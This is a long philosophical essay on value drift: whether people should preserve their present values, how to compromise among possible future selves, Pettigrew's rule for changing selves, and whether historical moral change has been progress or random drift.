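Different values can lead to the same outcome. Two councillors may vote for the same hospital, one out of compassion for the sick and the other out of pride in the town. If the compassionate one comes to care only about the town's reputation, the town may still get the hospital.

The stakes also depend on the successor's power. One of Worley's readers observed that the argument is strong for an AI with great influence over the future and weak for an ordinary person, especially one whose values are not unusual. If one voter among millions stops caring about clean rivers, they will stay about as clean. The argument is stronger for a whole generation, because its successors will control everything it leaves behind.

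A more technical objection denies that a rational agent must protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it has not yet failed before the change and no longer has the goal afterward. Their argument concerns only means-rationality, which requires people to adopt suitable means to their ends, not ends-rationality, which concerns whether reasons support the ends themselves.

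A critic answered with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic says her decision is irrational because, when she makes it, she still wants a blue wall and can't get one without pressing the button. Southan and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They hold that means-rationality allows a person to set herself up to fail at a goal she will no longer have when the failure comes.

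The critic has the stronger argument here. Ferrero (2012) notes in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that the uncontroversial requirements of rationality concern attitudes a person has at the same time, and that it is less clear whether any requirements hold across time. Marian breaks one of the uncontroversial requirements because, when she decides, she wants the wall blue, knows that she must press the button to make it blue, and chooses not to press it.

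Even if Southan and colleagues are right, a weaker argument for preserving values still holds. They accept that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely, and deny only that abandoning it is irrational. Gandhi's concern for the people he would kill if he took the pill is enough reason for him to refuse it, even if taking it would not be irrational.

### Values with accidental origins

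Gordon Worley, another LessWrong writer, thinks people should let their values drift. In his view, values are habits of judging things good or bad, and people who worry about drift mistake these habits for possessions they could lose. He says altruists care about helping others because conditions in their lives led them to, and if those conditions change, "so be it". He suspects that the wish to prevent drift comes from attachment to present values and fear of impermanence.

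One reader objected that every value has causes, so a person can't decide whether honesty is worth keeping just by learning that something caused her to value it. Worley's conclusion requires a further premise, such as that nobody should protect a value she might easily not have had. That premise is itself a judgement about what people should care about, and anyone who accepts it will have no values left to protect. The reader rejected it, and he thought himself lucky to have his values and meant to act on them.

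Worley replied that he was making no claim about what anyone should do and only found opposition to drift strange. He also said that he wouldn't consider any value worth preserving against drift, and that what people value should depend on what is useful in their circumstances. But what is useful also depends on a person's aims. Forgetting about the poor may help someone who moves to a rich neighbourhood get on with the neighbours, but it would defeat the aim of helping the poor.

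A related mistake is to think that the process that produced our values has the authority to revise them. In an older LessWrong discussion, one participant compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the function the chess computer Deep Blue used to evaluate positions, and argued that anyone who knew the aim was to win at chess could replace them. Another replied that if Deep Blue had loved those parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, whatever its programmers had wanted. People may have evolved to love their children because this spread their genes, but parents who learn this have no reason to start caring about genes instead.

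The origins of a value can still matter when they call into question something the person already cares about. If a woman discovers that she despises her neighbours only because a newspaper lied to her about them, her own concern for fairness gives her a reason to reconsider. But the discovery doesn't give her a reason to let her opinion of them drift, because the resulting attitude would have equally accidental causes and might be worse.

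Worley makes a better point when he says that some people who fear value drift are really afraid of learning more and changing their minds. He thinks that anyone who truly cares about altruism will keep choosing it until the world changes enough that she doesn't. One altruist replied that, living in the San Francisco Bay Area, she had seen extreme inequality so often that it no longer angered her as it once had. She had got used to it without learning anything that made it seem less important. Worley suggested that her values hadn't really changed, since she was still worried. He may be right, but if she ever stopped worrying, she would also lose her reason to do anything about it.

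### Openness to correction

Many people's present values include a wish to learn. One of Nesov's critics expected his values to change as he saw more of the future, and he wanted them to. He preferred decisions about the future to be made by people who had seen what it was like. He hoped to be one of them, but his preference held even if he died first. Such a person would have as much reason to refuse a pill that stopped him from ever changing his mind as Gandhi has to refuse the murder pill.

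A participant in the 2010 discussion compared a person's values to a complicated program that has not finished running, to explain how values can change yet stay the same in the sense that matters. Her current moral opinions are her best guesses about the program's eventual output. On this view, drift replaces the program, but a good argument only improves her guesses, so she can welcome it.

The analogy explains how someone can oppose drift and still welcome moral argument, but it assumes that each person has a definite program, which may not be true. A student who reads Tolstoy before Nietzsche might end up with a different morality than if she had read them in the opposite order, and find either route reasonable. Another participant raised the problem that someone could secretly change which arguments would persuade a person in future without changing any of her present opinions. She would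 notice nothing and could sincerely report that her values were intact.

Earlier generations were often confidently wrong, and people who know this have a further reason to leave room for correction. Peter (2005), in *Truth and Human Nature*, discusses Hanson's suggestion that disputes over how far to constrain our descendants come partly from "moral arrogance", with at least one generation overestimating its ability to know what is best. A person who suspects herself of this can want her grandchildren to correct her without believing that whatever they come to think will be right.

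Not everyone values openness. The argument for preserving present values gives a zealot who sees no good in being corrected a reason to resist even excellent arguments against his faith. He makes no mistake by his own standard, though others can still object to his faith or to what he does to protect it.

### What there is to preserve

The four-step argument assumes that a person's values already rank all possible futures, but real people's values can conflict and are incomplete. Someone may believe both that she should treat everyone's interests equally and that she should put her own children first. She cannot resolve this conflict without changing at least one of those beliefs, so preserving both exactly as they are preserves the conflict too. She also has no settled attitude towards situations she has never imagined, so she does not yet have values about them to preserve.

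Brian Kim draws on research suggesting that people often construct their preferences only when someone asks for them. An altruist who says she wants to give a tenth of her income may not have had that figure in mind until she read a pledge that proposed it. Kim argues that such findings pose a problem for the traditional view of instrumental rationality, which requires all of a person's beliefs and desires to be coherent with one another. He starts from the more modest requirement that a person's attitudes be coherent relative to a particular goal.

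A modest version of the argument is enough for Gandhi to refuse the pill. He doesn't need to rank every possible world, because he clearly objects to murder and the pill would plainly undermine that objection. The argument becomes weaker as it tries to protect more. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* surveys evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and hard to specify. It recommends theories based on ideal preferences, which are roughly what people would want if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. Anyone who wants to preserve her ideal preferences has already agreed to let her present opinions change.

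### Committed altruists

The argument is strongest for people with unusual values. An altruist who gives away half her income will be influenced mostly by people who give much less. Even if her values changed at random, there would be more ways for them to become ordinary than to become more demanding. Members of the effective altruism movement call this regression to the mean. One of them said that losing his altruistic motivation would be "a small moral tragedy" to his present self. He feared that many people in the movement would lose interest before their forties, when he expected most of them to achieve the most.

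The figures from Savoie's contacts fit this expectation but can't establish it. Across both groups, 45 per cent stayed at their original level. The share was higher in the more committed group, but the difference could easily be chance. Even if these contacts had been a random sample, such small numbers would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about a third to three quarters in the more committed group, and from about a fifth to nearly three fifths in the other. The figures also don't include people who had taken up some other demanding cause, so they don't show whether altruism fades faster than, say, enthusiasm for a political party.

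Worley is less troubled by such losses because he expects the movement to gain about as many people as it loses. That might keep its numbers steady, but newcomers who would have joined anyway don't make up for a particular loss. His objection about fairness is harder to answer. He says most of us would be disturbed if racists arranged incentives to keep one another racist despite contrary evidence, so altruists should be uneasy about doing the same. Another contributor noted that everyone who joins the movement has already drifted away from other values.

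The racists disturb us partly because of their racism and partly because they shield themselves from evidence. An altruist can preserve her values without shielding herself in this way. She can keep up with friends who give and go on reading about the lives of the people her money helps, and neither will stop her from noticing a good argument against giving. But if she avoids anyone who might criticise her charity, she is shielding herself from evidence as the racists do.

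Her reason for preserving her values is therefore a reason to resist changes she would not endorse if she understood their causes, such as losing interest because her colleagues never mention the poor. If she wants to be open to correction, wanting to preserve her values gives her no general reason to resist what she might learn. If she reads at fifty that her favourite charity does more harm than good, her present self would want her to check the evidence and, if it holds up, send the money elsewhere.

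## Present values as a compromise among possible future selves

The argument for preserving present values gives a reason only to the person who holds them now, and a successor with other values can ignore it. A different argument is meant to give the successor a reason too. A woman of twenty-five may become any of several people who care about different things. If she lets her values drift, which of those people will control her money and time depends on chance. Her present values include some of what each of them would care about. If she acts on those values now, or makes sure that she will still act on them later, all of her possible future selves may do better than they would by gambling on which of them gets control.

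The argument has no known author. It is a reconstruction based on bargaining theory and philosophers' work on choices that change the person who makes them.

It needs a condition on her present values. Let pᵢ be the chance that she becomes self i, and let Vᵢ score each outcome by that self's values. The condition is

V_now = Σ pᵢVᵢ.

In other words, she already cares about each end in proportion to the chance that she will become someone devoted to it. If she does, she can't prefer the gamble. None of the outcomes her possible selves would choose scores higher on V_now than the one she would choose today, so a gamble among them can't either. But this is only her own judgment, and her possible selves may not share it.

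### Two ends and one unit of money

Suppose the young woman has one unit of money to divide between a bird reserve and a music school. She is equally likely to become a birdwatcher who cares only about the reserve or a musician who cares only about the school. Each possible self values the square root of the share that goes to her own end, so each extra pound matters less than the one before. If the young woman waits, whoever she becomes will spend everything on one end. Each possible self then has an even chance of getting 1 or 0, for an expected value of 0.5. An even split gives each of them √0.5, or about 0.71. If we could ask them before it was settled which one she would become, both would choose the split.

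If each self instead values her share in direct proportion to its size, the split is worth 0.5 to each, the same as the lottery, so neither has any reason to prefer the split.

Now suppose the odds are 90 to 10 in favour of the birdwatcher, and go back to square roots. She expects 0.9 from the lottery and would get only 0.71 from an even split, so she refuses it. But an even split isn't what the formula recommends at those odds. If x is the reserve's share, the young woman's present values are

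V_now = 0.9√x + 0.1√(1 − x),

which is highest when x is 81/82, or just under 99 per cent. The birdwatcher then gets 0.994 and the musician gets 0.110, and each does slightly better than in the lottery. With square roots this works at any odds. If the birdwatcher's chance is p, the formula's division gives her p/√(p² + (1 − p)²), which is more than p unless the outcome is already certain.

| Odds | How each self values her share | Reserve's share | Birdwatcher: lottery, then division | Musician: lottery, then division |
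|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | square root | 50% | 0.50, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.71 |
| 50 to 50 | in proportion | 50% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 50 to 50 | square | 50% | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| 90 to 10 | square root | 50% | 0.90, 0.71 | 0.10, 0.71 |
| 90 to 10 | square root | 98.8% | 0.90, 0.994 | 0.10, 0.110 |

### When dividing gains nothing

The argument depends on diminishing returns or some other benefit of dividing resources. The third row of the table shows the case where returns increase. Half a concert hall is worth much less than half as much as a whole one, so two people who each want a hall would rather toss a coin for a whole one than build two halves. Many of the most important choices in a life are similar. For example, a woman who might become a devoted mother or a devoted explorer can't compromise by partly having a child.

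Dividing resources between the selves can still help when returns don't diminish, if the selves want different things. Suppose the young woman owns a stretch of coast and some savings. The birdwatcher puts 0.9 of her total value on the coast and 0.1 on the savings, and the musician does the reverse. An even lottery for the whole estate is worth 0.5 to each of them. If the coast goes to the reserve and the savings go to the school, each gets 0.9. People with several interests often do something similar by giving their evenings to one and their money to another.

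Without diminishing returns or gains from trade, the formula can recommend a split that is hardly a compromise. If value is proportional to money and the odds are 90 to 10, V_now is highest when the reserve gets everything, which leaves the musician with less than the lottery offered her. The discussion of *Geometric UDT*, a proposal in decision theory, includes a similar case in which someone whose settled preferences are half for rainbows and half for puppies should maximise only rainbows, presumably because they are slightly easier to produce.

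The proposal itself uses a different rule, adapted from the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining. *Geometric UDT* measures how much each party gains over what it would get without an agreement, and chooses the policy that maximises the product of those gains. The product is zero if any party gains nothing, so the rule doesn't sacrifice one party to another. In the 90-to-10 case with square roots, if the lottery is what happens without an agreement, the reserve gets about 92 per cent of the money, which gives the birdwatcher 0.96 and the musician 0.29. Both selves do better than the lottery under either rule, but the musician gets about 8 per cent of the money under this rule and about 1 per cent under the earlier one. So even when a compromise is possible, the argument doesn't determine which compromise is fair.

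### When present values don't match the odds

Present values need not match the odds exactly. At odds of 90 to 10, both selves prefer any division that gives the reserve between 81 and 99 per cent. The young woman would choose a division in that range if the reserve had between about 67 and 91 per cent of the weight in her present values.

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda combines a person's conflicting preferences in a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how strongly she holds each one now. That is a natural way to describe such a person, but how strongly she holds a preference today may have little to do with her chance of becoming someone whose life centers on it. A student may care intensely about poetry and only slightly about comfort, and still be far more likely to become a comfortable solicitor than a poet.

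The mismatch is worst for the people who most want to preserve their values. Suppose an altruist estimates her chance of staying committed at nine in 16, the rate in Savoie's more dedicated group, and expects that if she drifts she will care only about her family's security. She puts 90 per cent of her savings into a fund for charities. The remaining 10 per cent gives her family-minded self √0.1, or about 0.32, compared with 0.44 from the lottery. That self would have needed about 19 per cent of the savings to agree. The altruist's present values may still give her a strong reason to commit the money, but she can't honestly justify it as being for her family-minded self's benefit.

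A person may also come to care about something that has no place in her present values. A man who is indifferent to children may become devoted to his own child once the child is born. No weighting of his present concerns includes that devotion, because he doesn't yet have it even to a small degree. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like becoming a parent transformative, because they change some of a person's core values. They also make it hard to estimate the odds of each possible future self.

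### Selves who never exist

The expected values in the example apply before the draw. Once the young woman has become a birdwatcher, the whole unit would be worth 1 to her, while the division is worth 0.71, and the musician she might have become doesn't exist to object if she takes everything. The compromise therefore lasts only if she spends the money now or commits her later self to the division.

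Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a more ordinary case of the same difficulty. At one o'clock he would most like to spend five minutes on social media, and would rather stay off it altogether than spend thirty minutes there. But he knows that once he logs on, he will want the thirty minutes. He could install an app that logs him off after five minutes, though the app has a cost. Or he could plan to log off after five minutes and stick to the plan. On one theory, rationality requires him to follow whatever plan looked best when he made it. Pettigrew objects that, if so, anyone who made a plan for her whole life could never rationally act on a new preference.

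The compromise argument seems to escape this objection because the plan is meant to serve the later self as well, but it served her only in expectation. By the time she has to honour it, she knows she would have done better without it. The same is true of someone who bought fire insurance and had no fire, and we don't think she can ask for her premium back. But she chose to buy the insurance, unlike the birdwatcher, who never agreed to anything.

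Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) threatens the argument more directly. He considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. He argues that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she ought, prudentially, to do. On this view, only the values the young woman ends up with count, whether she becomes a birdwatcher or a musician. Drift then gives her 1 in either case, while the even split gives her 0.71. Drift looked bad only because the calculation included the losses of a self who would never exist.

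A defender can reply that a person's values are not only about her own life. The musician wants the school to do well, not merely to enjoy its success, and the school will suffer whether or not she exists. That is true, but it doesn't explain why anyone should serve the ends of a merely possible person. I could have become a stamp collector, but no one owes that possible collector anything. The best explanation is that the young woman already cares about the school as well as the reserve, and wants to support both. But then she is relying on the argument for preserving present values, and appealing to her possible selves adds little to it.

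Her possible future selves may still be useful as a check. If she notices that all the people she is likely to become would be appalled by how she is about to spend her money, she has a reason to ask whether her current enthusiasm is distorting her judgement.

### Chance and learning

The lottery treats a change of values as luck. If the young woman becomes a birdwatcher because she has learned something about birds that she would have wanted to know, the lottery calculation leaves out the most important fact about the change, which is why it happened.

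The discussion of *Geometric UDT* distinguishes two things that an even weighting of rainbows and puppies might mean. Someone might value both equally, or she might value only one and be unsure which. In the second case, the best outcome is to maximise the one she truly values, so she has a reason to find out which it is before she commits herself.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss a similar case in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Jane intends to give away her fortune but is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Splitting the money would look the same as the young woman's division between the reserve and the school, but Jane is unsure what is right, whereas the young woman is unsure whom she will become. If Jane expected to learn next year which theory is right, she would have a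 reason to wait that the young woman lacks.

The example can show how much learning it takes to change the result. Suppose only one of the two ends is worthwhile, the young woman thinks each is equally likely to be that one, and value is the square root of the share of the money the worthwhile end receives. If she splits the money evenly, she is certain of a value of 0.71. If she waits, her later self will spend everything on one end, and the expected value is the chance that this self has picked the right one. Waiting is better if that chance is above 71 per cent, but the chance would be only 50 per cent if her values had drifted at random. A person may therefore do well to defer to her later self if she expects to become better informed, but may not if she expects only to move to another city and make new friends.

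*A model of value drift* considers this trade-off for a series of agents who can each make a decision or pass it on. A social planner wants to gain from learning but avoid value drift. If knowledge keeps accumulating, the planner prefers a later decision, other things being equal. If preferences vary widely in the near term and converge later, it may be better to lock in an earlier decision that accommodates the agents who differ most. This is close to the compromise argument, except that the model also includes the gains from learning. Without a planner, the agents may mistime the decision. When drift is mild enough, each agent wants to delegate at least one period further, so together they push the decision several periods into the future.

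### Pettigrew's rule

Pettigrew (2018) also treats a person as a group of selves, but he gives their values a different role. *Choosing for Changing Selves* is about whose values should guide a decision when the chooser's values have changed or will change. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He preferred a life with more time for friends, but he knew he might come to value time with a child more if he adopted.

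One of his invented characters, Fernando, faces a version of the young altruist's problem. Fernando's pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he accepts, he can't reverse the decision later. He would like to sign up, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

Pettigrew's rule starts from utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much a person values it. The self who happens to be making the decision should use a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves:

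U(o) = a·u_past(o) + b·u_now(o) + c·u_future(o),

where o is an outcome and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. With more than three selves, the sum has more terms. The future selves who count for an outcome are those who would exist if it came about. When Pettigrew considers adopting a child, he therefore includes the values he would have as a parent, and when he considers staying childless, he includes the values he would have then.

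Aneri's case shows how much the choice can depend on the weights given to present and future selves. She can become a conservation officer or join the police. She slightly prefers conformity to self-direction, and conservation suits her present values. Police work would frustrate her now, but people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and in time it would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. Suppose she gives conservation 10 and police work 4, and that as a police officer she would come to give police work 10.5. If only her future self counted, she should join the police. If her present self has weight b and her future self has weight 1 − b, police work scores 4b + 10.5(1 − b). This is more than 10 only when b is below about 8 per cent, so the small gain in later satisfaction justifies changing her values only if she gives her present ones very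 little weight.

The rule doesn't require the weights to match the odds of becoming each self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post about the book, Pettigrew bases them on something like moral duties. A person owes her future selves some weight because her decisions affect them. She may also owe some to her past selves if they made sacrifices that put her where she is, and she may be permitted to give her present self a bit more than the others. These duties limit the weights but don't fully determine them, so two people in the same situation could reasonably choose differently.

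The rule doesn't automatically favour the compromise over the lottery either. Suppose the young woman is equally likely to become the birdwatcher or the musician, and past selves are left out. By her present values, spending everything on one end is worth 0.5 and the even split is worth 0.71. Whoever she becomes will value spending everything on her own end at 1 and the split at 0.71. If her present self has weight b, the lottery scores 0.5b + (1 − b) and the split scores 0.71. The split wins only if b is more than about 59 per cent, so a person who gave her future selves as much weight as her present self would let her values drift.

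Pettigrew rejects some simpler answers. One is that people's deeper preferences never really change, which Ammann also disputes. It is hard to find a preference that a parent held equally strongly before and after the child arrived and that explains both their earlier reluctance to have a child and their later devotion to it. Another answer is that people should consult their meta-preferences, but these often change too. Someone who is glad to be child-free may, as a parent, be glad to be the sort of person who puts children first.

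Deborah is a harder case for his own rule. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk, and she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she prefers having it to having any other. If her future self's values get enough weight, the rule implies that she should conceive now. Most people would think that a mistake and would blame the weights. But that judgement comes from a view about which of her attitudes is a good guide to the choice, not from averaging her selves' values, and her later love, however admirable, is a poor guide to whether she should have waited.

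### Comparing one self's values with another's

We need a common scale to average the values of different selves. Utility functions don't supply one, because their numbers represent only the order and relative strength of a person's preferences. If we multiply all of one self's numbers by ten, they describe her preferences just as well, but she gets ten times the influence in a weighted average.

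The two-ends example avoided this problem by giving each self 1 for her best outcome and 0 for her worst, a convention that Pettigrew's book discusses as the Zero-One Rule. The rule makes the result depend on the best and worst outcomes each self can imagine, even though it looks fair. Suppose the musician comes to dream of a conservatoire that would cost ten units, and assigns 1 to that outcome. Receiving the entire unit available is then worth only √0.1, or 0.32, on her new scale. At even odds, the formula now gives the school about 9 per cent of the money instead of half. She wants the school no less than before, but she would now prefer the lottery to this division.

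We can claim that both selves would accept a particular split without putting their values on a common scale. Each compares the split with the lottery by her own values, and rescaling her numbers doesn't change the result. But we need a common scale to say which split V_now recommends, because the weights in the formula have no meaning until we fix the units. Whether a person's present values match the odds therefore depends on the choice of units, so she can't discover it by examining her feelings.

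Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, doubts that there is any common scale for possible selves. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. Whichever she chooses, she will strongly prefer that life to the alternative and be happy with her choice. Baumann sets her present preferences aside because he takes her to be asking what will be good for her later. Each life would completely satisfy the preference of the self who lives it, but this doesn't make the lives equally good, since a person can completely satisfy a preference for something awful.

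A more promising approach is to compare how well each life would satisfy Simone's preferences as a whole. Bricker, in *Prudence* (1980), and Bykvist both propose versions of this. Bricker holds that whether someone lived prudently depends on the person's own concept of the good, and he recognises that this concept is hard to define for people whose values keep changing. According to Baumann, both assume without argument that the comparison is possible. He asks how we should combine satisfied and unsatisfied preferences into a score for a whole life, and points out that a score from 0 to 1 depends on the range of options a particular self considers. He thinks measuring happiness instead doesn't help, because happiness depends on the limits of a person's experience, her sophistication and her standards. He concludes that in many big decisions neither option is better for the person, and the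 two are not equally good either.

His conclusion is plausible for Simone, whose possible lives both go well by their own standards, but less plausible as a general rule. If childless Simone would be content and Simone the mother would spend years in despair, we could say which life was better without agreeing on an exact scale. People also keep many of their values when other values change. Both versions of Simone will probably hate toothache about equally, and that shared dislike could serve as a rough unit of comparison. Pettigrew's book considers similar methods, which look for outcomes, or differences between outcomes, that different selves value equally.

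Comparing Simone's two futures may require a common zero as well as a common unit, because the mother exists in only one future and the childless woman only in the other. Even if both agree on how much worse a toothache makes a day, they may have no way to tell whether an ordinary day as a mother is better than an ordinary day without children. The difficulty is smaller for a person whose values change gradually, because each self overlaps a great deal with the one before. It is greatest for the transformative choices that led Pettigrew to the problem.

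### Whether prudence is a negotiation

The philosopher Ben Bradley argues in *The Sacrificer's Dilemma* that prudence is not a negotiation between selves. His targets include Pettigrew and Dale Dorsey. Dorsey argues in *Prudence and past selves* (2018) that a person can still benefit her past selves, and that traditional accounts of prudence can't easily accommodate this.

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, illustrates the objection most clearly. For years she wanted to be a musician. She has since lost all interest in music and in the emotional side of life, and is committed to studying particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Suppose her younger self gave up holidays and friendships to practise. If Blandine's selves are like members of a group, the physicist has benefited from the discipline that the musician acquired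 through those sacrifices, and may owe her something in return, perhaps even to join the band.

That seems the wrong way to think about what is good for Blandine. Members of a group can have separate interests, so one can lose for another's gain. When Blandine skipped a holiday at eighteen, the same person gave up the holiday and got whatever came of skipping it. A debt also normally has a creditor who can cancel it. If Blandine is both debtor and creditor, she can cancel the debt whenever she likes, and if only her younger self could cancel it, nobody ever can. The young Russian's case is different because his wife made her promise to another person.

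A defender of Pettigrew can answer that the group is a model and doesn't require several people to live in one body. Pettigrew points out that versions of the idea appear in Hume and, on some readings, in the Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging self. Parfit's view that psychological connectedness comes in degrees also makes it more natural to treat distant selves somewhat like different people. Someone who rejects talk of negotiation must still decide how much Fernando's later wish to help his children should count against his present wish to help strangers, and weights are one way to state the answer even without the group model.

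But the reasons for the weights also come from the picture. Pettigrew says that a person must consider her future selves because her decisions affect them, and her past selves because she may owe them gratitude. These reasons hold between different people. If Bradley is right, they don't carry over to a single life, and the weighted average needs another defence. Pettigrew also gives a more formal argument for averaging. If one self values an outcome at 4 and another at 10, any figure outside that range is further from both of them than it needs to be. This supports taking some average, but it doesn't determine how much either self should count.

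The compromise argument is more open to objection than Pettigrew's rule, since some of the parties to its bargain will never exist. It is strongest when the question is about effects on others rather than prudence. The young woman can ask what will happen to the birds and the pupils, instead of what would be good for the birdwatcher or the musician she might become. The birds and pupils will exist whichever self she becomes, and they have no reason to want their prospects to depend on chance.

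## Whether past moral change was progress or drift

In the lottery between the birdwatcher and the musician, a change of values is a matter of luck. If whole societies' values have also changed by luck, the present generation has no reason to expect its grandchildren's values to be better than its own. Many people see progress in history instead, because most societies once accepted slavery and crowds once enjoyed watching a cat burn alive, while hardly anyone now defends either. But we judge these changes by present values, so any changes that led to those values would look like progress to us.

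### How a random walk resembles progress

In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this objection to Subhan, a character from one of his dialogues. Subhan says that a random walk can look like inevitable progress to someone who measures progress only by difference from the present.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a society's attitude to some moral question is a point on a line, and each generation moves it one unit left or right on the toss of a coin. The distance between today's attitude and the attitude n generations ago is the sum of n steps, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, each of which is +1 or −1. Squaring this sum gives n terms of the form sᵢ², which all equal 1, and many products of two different steps, which average zero because the tosses are independent. So

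E[(distance n generations back)²] = n.

If attitudes move one unit in a random direction each generation, the typical distance between present attitudes and those of n generations ago is the square root of n. That distance is 10 units for a hundred generations ago, 5 for twenty-five generations ago and 2 for four generations ago. A historian who plotted these distances would see past attitudes getting steadily closer to her own, although no step favoured any direction.

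The expected squared distance n generations into the future is also n. A person at any point on the walk would therefore expect her descendants to move away from her values, just as her ancestors seem to have approached them. Someone who lived a hundred generations ago would see the change from his time to ours as a decline.

One possible answer is that we don't think we are the peak of morality. Yudkowsky is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees and can easily imagine a later civilisation that regards them as people and condemns us for how we treated them. He grants that this doesn't prove past changes were progress. Someone can be modest about her own values and still be wrong about how she came to have them.

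### Looking for a direction

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) outlines a test of moral progress that doesn't measure how close past values were to present ones. He imagines scoring many cultures over centuries on 26 values, such as racial equality and sexual purity, from −1 to +1. Suppose the right score for one value is +0.8. If history tends towards justice, cultures near +0.8 should stay near it, and cultures at −0.6 should move slowly towards it, with setbacks. If values change at random, cultures should be no more likely to stay near one score than another, and different cultures should move in different directions.

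The test is more necessary for many values than for one, because the illusion of progress is smoother. If 26 attitudes each follow the coin-toss walk, their total squared distance from the present typically differs from its average by only about 28 per cent. A single attitude can easily cross today's position and leave it again, but the whole set will seem to approach the present fairly steadily.

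A trend within one civilisation is poor evidence of an overall direction. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) is a dialogue about the philosopher Michael Huemer's case for moral progress. One speaker points out that the West barely colonised anyone before about 1450 and then colonised widely for centuries, so an observer in 1750 could have concluded that history tends towards colonialism. The other replies that emancipation, free speech, women's rights and decolonisation all point the same way. These changes do fit together, but people usually find some coherence in the values of their own time, and a colonial official could have done the same.

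One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed counting how often moral judgements have reversed, since a random walk should reverse more often than a process with a direction. This test would identify a walk decided by coin tosses, which reverses on half its steps. It would miss a random walk with momentum, which tends to repeat its last step, a possibility that one of Schwitzgebel's readers raised. Suppose one society has a 70 per cent chance of improving at each step. It reverses 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Another society has no preferred direction but repeats its last step 58 per cent of the time, so it reverses just as often.

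Schwitzgebel suggests comparing cultures to tell moral progress from drift. If ten cultures each took up one of two equally likely lasting directions by chance, the odds that all ten would take up the same one are 1 in 512. But this calculation assumes that the cultures are independent, and conquest, trade and imitation have left very few that are. Cultures might also share a direction for reasons unrelated to morality. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that capitalism might be pushing every culture the same way, whether or not that way is better.

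### Progress and the passage of time

A direction in past moral change would therefore not show that the change was good. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, uses "moral progress" only for changes that the person judging them considers improvements, perhaps because they come closer to an objective truth or result from better knowledge and reasoning. He calls himself a "moral quasi-realist". He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his present choices if he had learned and reflected more. He expects most readers to see the growing acceptance of homosexuality as progress. If someone shrugs it off as a random change, he says only that the two of them deeply disagree.

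Under Karnofsky's definition, a person can believe in moral progress without assuming that whatever comes later is better. The definition doesn't establish how much of history has been progress. A change that someone today counts as progress could count as a decline for a devout man of 1400 using the same definition.

One of Karnofsky's readers argued that past moral improvement may not predict future improvement, because a process that once produced a good change may later produce a bad one. He imagined that moral opinions spread partly because they sound good and feel good to believe, and partly because they help people survive and raise children. As societies grew richer, the appeal of an opinion may have come to matter more, and harsh opinions about gay people may have lost ground as a result. That change would be good, but the same pressure might later spread opinions that sound kind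 and do harm. Karnofsky replied that he had never proposed deferring to whatever future people think. He asks what a person would think after doing things he expects to lead to progress, such as learning and reflection.

This exchange shifts the question from the changes to their causes, since we can approve of a change without having any reason to trust what produced it.

### Two kinds of change

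Stuart Armstrong thinks that some parts of morality have progressed and others have drifted. The clear examples of progress are changes that help people who were once mistreated, such as the decline of slavery and racism. As a test, he asks whether it would be better for a man to be free if he would benefit and society would lose nothing. Armstrong thinks almost everyone in history would have said yes. Defenders of slavery claimed that some people were better off as slaves, which was nearly always false, or that slavery's benefits to others justified it.

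Armstrong sees no such direction in other changes. Someone from the past might be horrified that we hardly see our second cousins and gossip about celebrities instead of our neighbours. He might also despise us for leaving courts and officials to settle insults that he would have avenged himself. We could say that our system is fairer and more efficient, but he could reply that it has made us servile. Cultures also strike different balances between pride and humility, or honesty and tact. Armstrong sees no reason to think these balances are improving and expects them to keep shifting.

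The programmer and writer Wei Dai objected that slavery and racism might belong in the same category as honour and family. If there are no objective moral facts, he argued, slave owners may simply have given their own welfare more weight than that of their slaves, and many white people may have valued racial hierarchy for its own sake. He quoted secessionists from the American South, one of whom told white men who owned no slaves that their colour was a "title of nobility" that emancipation would destroy. Someone who valued his rank in that way would count the slaves' freedom itself as a loss.

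Armstrong replied that valuing extended families differs from valuing slavery, because someone who thinks families should stick together can want this for other people's families too. He accepted that racism could become an ultimate value, perhaps after starting as an excuse for a profitable practice.

His reply doesn't fully separate the two cases, because some defenders of hierarchy also had an ideal for everybody. Another reader of Armstrong's quoted a hymn of 1848 in which God assigns the rich man to his castle and the poor man to his gate. A believer could want every society to keep that order and accept a low place in it himself. Armstrong also assumes in his test question that freeing the slave costs society nothing, although the two sides' dispute was about the cost to slave owners.

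But Wei Dai's examples cover only the masters' views. Many enslaved people fought, fled or sued for their freedom. People who say that the past accepted slavery usually leave out those with the most reason to object to it. No comparable group had been demanding the decline of honour, although women whose brothers might kill them over an insult to the family come close. Armstrong's two classes therefore differ in degree, according to how many people at the time would have welcomed the change for themselves.

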